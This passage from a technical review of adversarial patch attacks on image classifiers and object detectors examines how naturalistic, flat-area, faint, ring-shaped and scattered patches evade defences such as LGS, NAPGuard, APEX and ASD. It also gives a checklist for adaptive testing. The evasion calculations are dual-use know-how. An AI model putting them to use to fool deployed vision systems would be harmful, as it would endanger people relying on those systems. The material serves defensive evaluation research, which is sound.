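Evading detection weakens some attacks more than others. Limiting entropy greatly weakened Tarchoun and colleagues' patches, whereas Arvinte and colleagues' adaptive attacker still succeeded on most images. The effect of evasion on an attack therefore has to be measured separately for each statistic.

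### Detecting a signature and then removing it

*We Can Always Catch You*, first released in 2021 and published in revised form in 2025, describes both a detector and an attack on it. The detector looks for a signature, a feature that existing patches share and ordinary image regions usually lack. The signature comes from visual explanations of the model's behaviour, which show the regions that influence its output. The paper's improved method of making patches produced some that evaded this detector, so the signature was not essential for fooling the model.

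The paper's search for image blocks with high two-dimensional entropy depends only on pixel values, so an attacker can compute this entropy without the protected model, just as with neighbour differences. A visual explanation depends on the model as well as the pixels, so the attacker needs access to the model or a good substitute. This requirement makes evasion harder for an outsider but offers little protection against an attacker who already has the model.

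The paper's second detector checks whether an image's content is semantically consistent, meaning whether the things the model recognises in it fit together. It uses no signature, and lowering the differences between neighbouring pixels does not directly help an attacker evade it. But it takes more computation than a pixel test, and it must be tested separately against attacks adapted to it.

Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could substantially evade existing defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that patches generally share. The result for random components needs some caution, because Athalye and colleagues showed that randomness can make a defence look strong by giving the attacker unreliable gradients, and that attackers can overcome this by averaging over many random draws. A detector that randomly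 shifts its windows would need to be tested against an attack that does this. Random shifts would also do little against a patch that is smooth at every window position.

### A checklist for adaptive tests

The standard for such tests goes back to Carlini and Wagner (2017), who got past ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* by writing new objectives for the attacks. They advised researchers to use strong attacks, include attackers who know the detector, and report false alarms as well as detections. They also recommended testing on more than the simplest images and releasing the code. For a detector based on pixel differences, a credible test should meet these conditions:

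1. The attacker knows the difference formula, normalisation, window layout and threshold. Keeping them secret may help in practice, but the test should not rely on it.
2. The attack's objective includes the detector's score, and the testers try several weights $c$. If the weight is too low, the detector flags the patches; if it is too high, the patches no longer fool the model.
3. The testers check the gradient by slightly changing a few pixels and running the real system. In the LGS example above, this check would have shown immediately that the identity function predicts the wrong direction.
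4. A patch counts as successful only if it fools the model and raises no alarm. The testers fix the threshold beforehand and state its false-positive rate on clean images.
5. The attack runs until extra steps and new random starts no longer improve it. As a control, the testers also enlarge the patch, because an attack that fails even when it can change the whole image is probably faulty.
6. The attacker can try many positions, and an image counts as lost if any of them works.
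7. The adaptive attack does at least as well against the complete system as the unaware one. An attacker who knows the detector can always choose the unaware attacker's patch, so a worse result means that the optimisation failed.
8. The results cover several thresholds and patch sizes, and the testers release the code and patches so that others can try stronger attacks.

Wang and colleagues recently tested their own defence, APEX, which combines a texture map with a boundary map, against an attacker assumed to have full access to the object detector and to the defence's code and data. Starting from AdvPatch, they wrote three modified objectives to interfere with different parts of APEX. These objectives disrupt the search for boxes that may contain a person, make the patch statistically more similar to its background, and disturb the edges in the boundary map.

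APEX still located the adaptive patches in the published examples. After repair, average precision was slightly lower than under the ordinary attack, and Wang and colleagues call this partial robustness. They argue that the attacker can weaken a patch's unusual statistics but not remove them, because the patch has to work in new images. This is plausible for a patch meant for many backgrounds, but an attacker who knows the exact scene could match the scene's statistics much more closely.

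APEX also has no fixed threshold that the attacker can stay below. It marks the highest 15% of the values in the combined map within each box, so a patch has to look less unusual than its surroundings to avoid being marked. This makes evasion harder to plan than with LGS, but APEX therefore always marks something, even in a clean image.

The test is less convincing on the fifth condition because all four objectives, including the original one, ran for 500 epochs, or rounds of training, although the three adaptive ones needed more to converge. The adaptive patches may therefore have been further from their full strength than the ordinary patch. An epoch took 18 seconds with the original objective and 25, 40 and 50 seconds with the others. Even the slowest run took only about seven hours, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who can reuse the finished patch. Running the adaptive objectives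 longer would show whether APEX still resists them.

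## Patches that are smooth, natural-looking, faint or very small

Some patches pass a pixel-difference test although their makers were only trying to create a patch that people overlook, or one that keeps working when the camera moves. Depending on the kind of patch, it passes because neighbouring pixels hardly differ, because they differ but the window average hides it, or because the average is high but no higher than in the rest of the picture.

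### Naturalistic patches

To make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, an attacker usually optimises the input to a generative model (a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture) instead of the pixels. This limits the patch to pictures the model can generate, which tend to be about as smooth as the photographs it was trained on. The window averages then fall within the range of clean images, so no threshold separates patches from clean images.

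Making a patch look natural weakens the attack somewhat. In the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, naturalistic patches harmed person detection much less than the noisier T-SEA patches did.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, measured how well LGS locates adversarial patches, although LGS was not designed to draw boxes around them. They used average precision and counted a predicted box as correct only if its IoU with the patch exceeded 50%. LGS scored between 4.09% and 6.38% on three kinds of naturalistic patch. It also scored only 2.95% to 13.13% on five less natural attacks, so the natural look can't explain most of the failure.

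Wu and colleagues argue that naturalistic patches fool detectors because their high frequencies resemble those of the surroundings, but the 2025 benchmark rejected this explanation.

### Patches made of flat areas

Resizing an image weakens fine patterns, so *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) builds patches from areas of uniform colour. At each training step, a standard algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close in both colour and position, and every pixel takes the mean colour of its group. On the backward pass, each pixel receives the average loss gradient of its group, so the whole area changes colour together. The borders between areas can move because SLIC regroups the pixels as training goes on.

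On the INRIA photographs, the best of these patches lowered the average precision of the object detector YOLOv2 to 16.28%. AdvPatch, an earlier attack with similar training but no groups, lowered it to 24.97%, and a patch of random pixels lowered it only to 92.23%. Flat areas clearly did not ruin the attack, although some of the lead over AdvPatch may be luck, because Bagley and colleagues chose their best patches after trying many numbers of groups and other settings. They did not test the patches against any defence.

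A simple example shows what a difference test would measure. Take a patch of flat squares, each 10 pixels wide and 100 levels brighter or darker than the squares beside it. Along a row, nine neighbouring pairs out of ten are equal and the tenth differs by 100, so the mean horizontal difference is

$$\frac{9 \times 0 + 1 \times 100}{10} = 10$$

In random noise, the mean absolute difference between neighbouring pixels is 85 levels. Ordinary texture is much closer to the patch. If its brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.98, as in Barthelmé's photograph, their differences have a standard deviation of $50\sqrt{2(1-0.98)} = 10$ levels.

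LGS also counts vertical differences, which raises the patch's mean gradient magnitude to about 19. A window of 15 by 15 pixels contains one or two borders in each direction, and its mean is 13, 19 or 26 levels depending on its alignment with the squares. In an image whose steepest gradient is 250 levels, the threshold is 25. LGS windows start every 10 pixels, which is the width of a square, so all windows inside the patch have the same alignment. None of these windows exceeds the threshold at three quarters of the possible patch positions, and all of them slightly exceed it at the rest.

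The patches that Bagley and colleagues made may be rougher than the example. Their attack failed with fewer than about 1,000 groups, and the two patches they selected had 3,600 and 4,000. In a patch of 300 by 300 pixels, 1,000 groups would average 90 pixels each, about the size of the example's squares, but 3,600 would average 25. Squares 5 pixels wide with the same 100-level steps have a mean gradient magnitude of 38, which LGS would flag. Scaling the patch down to fit a person in the picture shrinks these areas further. If the 300-pixel patch ends up 60 pixels wide, each 5-pixel area becomes a single pixel. Flat areas therefore evade the test mainly when the patch is close to the camera.

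Edge density works better on the example than the average difference. With a cut-off of 50 levels, it marks 19% of the patch's pixels, compared with 6.7% of the pixels in a window crossed by one straight edge. Entropy works worse, because Jedi detects patches by their high entropy, and a 50 by 50 area made up of 25 flat squares has at most $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ bits.

### Faint patches in textured places

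An attacker can slightly alter part of a photograph instead of covering it. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) did this within a square of 84 by 84 pixels, or 14% of a 224 by 224 image. The attack uses two maps to position the square. One shows which parts of the image support the correct label, and the other shows where neighbouring pixels already vary a lot, because people rarely notice changes there. The attack multiplies the maps and places the square where the products add up to the highest total. It then lightens or darkens the original pixels while keeping their basic colour, with a penalty on changes in smooth areas.

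A difference test is poor at detecting a patch whose changes are placed where neighbouring pixels already differ widely. Suppose the differences between neighbours on a gravel path have a standard deviation of 20 levels, and the attack adds independent differences with a standard deviation of 8. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{20^2 + 8^2} \approx 21.5$, an increase of 8%. On a blank wall, where sensor noise alone gives a standard deviation of 3 levels, the same attack would almost triple it.

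The patches still made the classifier ResNet-50 output "toaster" in 99.5% of attempts. In a study with 28 participants, people identified the attacked image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for MPGD, a simpler attack that changes each pixel by at most 16 levels. Dutta and Zhang also tested the finished patches against six defences that the attack was not designed to evade. The table gives the share of attempts that still produced the target label.

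| Attack | No defence | Jedi | Digital watermarking | SAC | Jujutsu | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 100% | 50.9% | 54.0% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| MPGD | 97.8% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 11.6% | 95.1% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 78.6% | 89.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The test did not include LGS. The most similar defences tested were Jedi and DiffPAD, which both look for the patch in the pixels without using the classifier. Jedi stopped about one in five IAP attacks, more than any other defence tested. DiffPAD stopped almost none, probably because a faint patch leaves only a small difference between the image and its restored version.

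Dutta and Zhang mention that their update ignores a pixel's neighbours, so single pixels can become unnaturally bright or dark. Averaging over a window would mostly hide these pixels. A test of the largest differences could find them, but gravel and foliage contain such pixels too.

### Thin patches along a sign's edge

Ji and colleagues use ring-shaped patches that follow the rim of a traffic sign. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in their 128 by 128 images. The training loss includes the ring's total variation and a term that penalises any frequency that is stronger in the ring than in the background. They used no detector, but their training penalises the differences between neighbouring pixels that a difference test measures.

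Even a rough ring would be hard to flag. A straight piece 5 pixels wide fills at most a third of a 15-pixel window. If the rest of the window is flat and the threshold is 25 levels, the ring's mean gradient must be at least 75 to reach the threshold. Each straight side also overlaps at most two neighbouring rows or columns of windows, so a rule that requires a 3 by 3 block of flagged windows would miss the ring.

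After up to 100 rounds of training, the attack fooled four sign classifiers in 80.08% to 91.95% of attempts on 265 images. When Ji and colleagues printed the attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the success rate was 78.3% on the classifier used to make the patches and 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three. Wider rings worked better but covered more of the sign. The team tested no defence, so the argument about windows has not yet been tested experimentally.

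### Tiny and scattered patches

Averaging weakens the signal further as the patch shrinks. One white pixel on a black surface creates the steepest gradient an image can contain, yet the mean of an LGS window around it is only 0.011, about a ninth of the threshold. (The residual network of Arvinte and colleagues, which has no such windows, caught 60% of successful single-pixel attacks on very small images.)

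Single pixels rarely fool a classifier on larger photographs, but many small pieces together can. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides the image into squares of 7 by 7 pixels and uses an optimiser to choose which ones to change. Changing 3% of a 224 by 224 image alters about 30 squares, spread widely across it. These squares are not a patch in the strict sense, because they do not lie in one region. The attack also covers random parts of the image during training, so that the remaining squares still fool the classifier when a defence removes some of them.

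The size of the squares happens to help the attacker, because random noise in a 7 by 7 corner falls just short of flagging an LGS window, as calculated earlier. But a window can contain several squares, and the photograph's own texture adds to the mean.

DorPatch also smooths its squares, with a penalty called the structural loss:

$$L_{str} = \sum_i \frac{1}{V_i}\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} (x_i - x_j)^2\right) \min_{j \in N(i)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

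Here $N(i)$ contains the neighbours of pixel $i$, and $V_i$ is the variance of the original image around it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and its four neighbours have 100, 100, 100 and 200. The smallest squared difference is zero, so the pixel adds nothing to the loss even though it lies on a sharp edge. A pixel of 200 surrounded by four of 100 adds $40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 / V_i$. The loss therefore penalises isolated specks but not outlines. Dividing by $V_i$ reduces the penalty for changes in textured areas.

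He and colleagues tested the result against LGS and Hayes's digital watermarking, using 1,000 images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. The table gives accuracy with 3% of the area changed.

| Attack | No defence | LGS | Digital watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.0% | 90.9% |
| LaVAN | 7.4% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| DorPatch | 3.1% | 35.9% | 19.6% |

This is the most direct evidence that LGS can fail against an attack that was not optimised against it. The attacker had no access to the defence, but He and colleagues said that an inconspicuous patch should withstand the suppression of large image gradients, so they knew about this kind of defence when they designed the loss.

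Training without the structural loss raised accuracy under LGS to 75.5%. Smoothness thus accounts for about 40 points of the gap to LaVAN, and scattering and the other features of DorPatch for roughly 24. The attack would probably do even better in flat parts of the image, because the textured areas that hide the patch from people also push windows over the LGS threshold. He and colleagues note this trade-off.

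LGS did better with a LaVAN patch (99.8%) than without one (96.0%). Its normalisation would explain this, because a patch with steep gradients lowers every other score in the image. Digital watermarking also did better with a patch, probably because the patch draws the blacked-out area away from the main object.

Smaller windows would catch smaller pieces but would also respond more to outlines. A full-strength edge one pixel wide gives a 7-pixel window a mean of 0.143, which is above the LGS threshold. The builder would have to raise the threshold, which would let smoother pieces through.

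Scattered patches take longer to set up in the physical world. For a printed attack covering 12% of a street sign, He and colleagues needed about 30 minutes to cut out and mount the pieces, compared with 5 minutes for a single patch. With the pieces in place, the classifier labelled none of the 1,000 sampled video frames correctly.

### NAPGuard's learned detector

A network trained on examples might be able to separate patches from pictures even if a formula cannot. Wu and colleagues trained an object detector with a single class, "patch". Their training and test sets contain 9,266 images with 25 different patches, 15 of them naturalistic.

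Ordinary training could teach the network to rely on roughness, which would fail on naturalistic patches. NAPGuard therefore also trains it on a sharpened copy of each image, made by subtracting the second difference from every pixel. A pixel 20 levels brighter than its four neighbours ends up 100 levels above their original value. Sharpening also roughens the surroundings, so roughness becomes a poor clue to the patch's location. One loss term trains the network to find the patch in the sharpened copy, and another trains it to compute similar features from both versions.

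NAPGuard first removes fine detail from a new image with a frequency filter and finds areas where the filtered values are well above average. It then blurs these areas in the original image and leaves the rest sharp. Wu and colleagues intend this to suppress natural content and make the patch stand out, but the rule as written selects bright areas, so it would also blur a bright patch.

NAPGuard reports an average gain of 60.24% (apparently percentage points) over earlier methods in locating naturalistic patches. In the 2025 benchmark, however, it recovered less than half of the precision that object detectors lost to such patches.

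NAPGuard needs many labelled patches, and its makers have to keep adding new kinds. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object that NAPGuard was not tested against adaptive attackers. Such a test matters because NAPGuard is mostly an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy can easily compute a loss gradient through it.

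### Spectral decomposition

The defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), compares neighbouring areas at several scales instead of only neighbouring pixels. It uses the Haar wavelet, the simple filter described earlier that splits an image into averages and details. Each level repeats the split on the previous averages, so level 1 compares single pixels, level 2 compares blocks of 2 by 2, level 3 blocks of 4 by 4, and so on. ASD works as follows:

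1. Convert the image to grey and compute the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details at each level.
2. Combine the three directions into one strength per position and average it over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood.
3. Mark positions at level $i$ where the average exceeds $\theta_i = 2^{i-1}\theta$.
4. Enlarge the marked areas to full size and merge those of all levels.
5. Blur the merged area and pass the image to the object detector.

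The threshold doubles at each level because the Haar filter doubles the averages, so it always corresponds to the same brightness difference $\theta$. A checkerboard of flat squares, each 8 pixels wide and differing from its neighbours by 100 in brightness, shows why the coarser levels help. If the squares line up with the wavelet's blocks, levels 1 to 3 return zero everywhere because every comparison falls inside a square. Level 4 compares whole squares and returns the full brightness difference of 100.

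Comparing neighbouring pixels at several scales can reveal patches made up of flat areas. However, a straight outline can fill a third of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, far more than its share of a local gradients smoothing (LGS) window, and combining results from different scales also combines their false alarms. Converting the image to grey hides patterns whose colours differ but are equally bright. For a faint patch in a textured area, extra scales help only if the attack also changes the coarse structure.

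The evidence for the signal comes from a small comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They made five patches with AdvPatch and five with AdvTexture, an attack that covers a whole garment, and compared them with 16 clean crops from INRIA. Patches from both attacks had clearly stronger details than the crops at the five finest levels. At the sixth level, details in the AdvPatch patches were about as strong as those in the crops.

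ASD relies on its final object detector to resist adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues use a detector that has gone through adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images with faint adversarial noise. An attacker who keeps a patch below $\theta$ at every scale can use only low contrast, and the trained detector should resist much of that. Against attacks designed specifically for ASD, the combination of masking and adversarial training beat earlier defences by 21.73% in average precision. This figure measures how well the whole system finds people, so it does not separate the effects of masking and adversarial training or give a detection rate for patches. A further attack would most obviously use patterns that are too weak to be masked but stronger than the noise used in training.

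### APEX and diluted signals

A small patch can also be hard to detect from statistics computed over a whole image. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.08% of a 1920 by 1080 video frame, so it barely affects the frame's average or its distribution of values. The same patch covers 6.4% of a 100 by 250 pixel box around the person carrying it.

APEX, the 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, uses this by computing its texture and boundary maps separately for each box that may contain a person, then looking for the highest values within the box. A patch then has to stand out only from the person's clothes and the nearby background, rather than from the whole street scene. Even so, in the tests described earlier, APEX missed more naturalistic patches than noisy ones and raised more false alarms.

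Besides pixel statistics, APEX needs an object detector to supply the boxes and a segmentation model to outline the patch. An attacker can target the boxes, because a patch that suppresses even weak signs of a person leaves APEX with no box to search. Wang and colleagues tried this in one of their adaptive attacks. APEX largely withstood it, although the attack may not have reached full strength. APEX also can't detect a ring on a traffic sign, because the ring lies outside any person's box.
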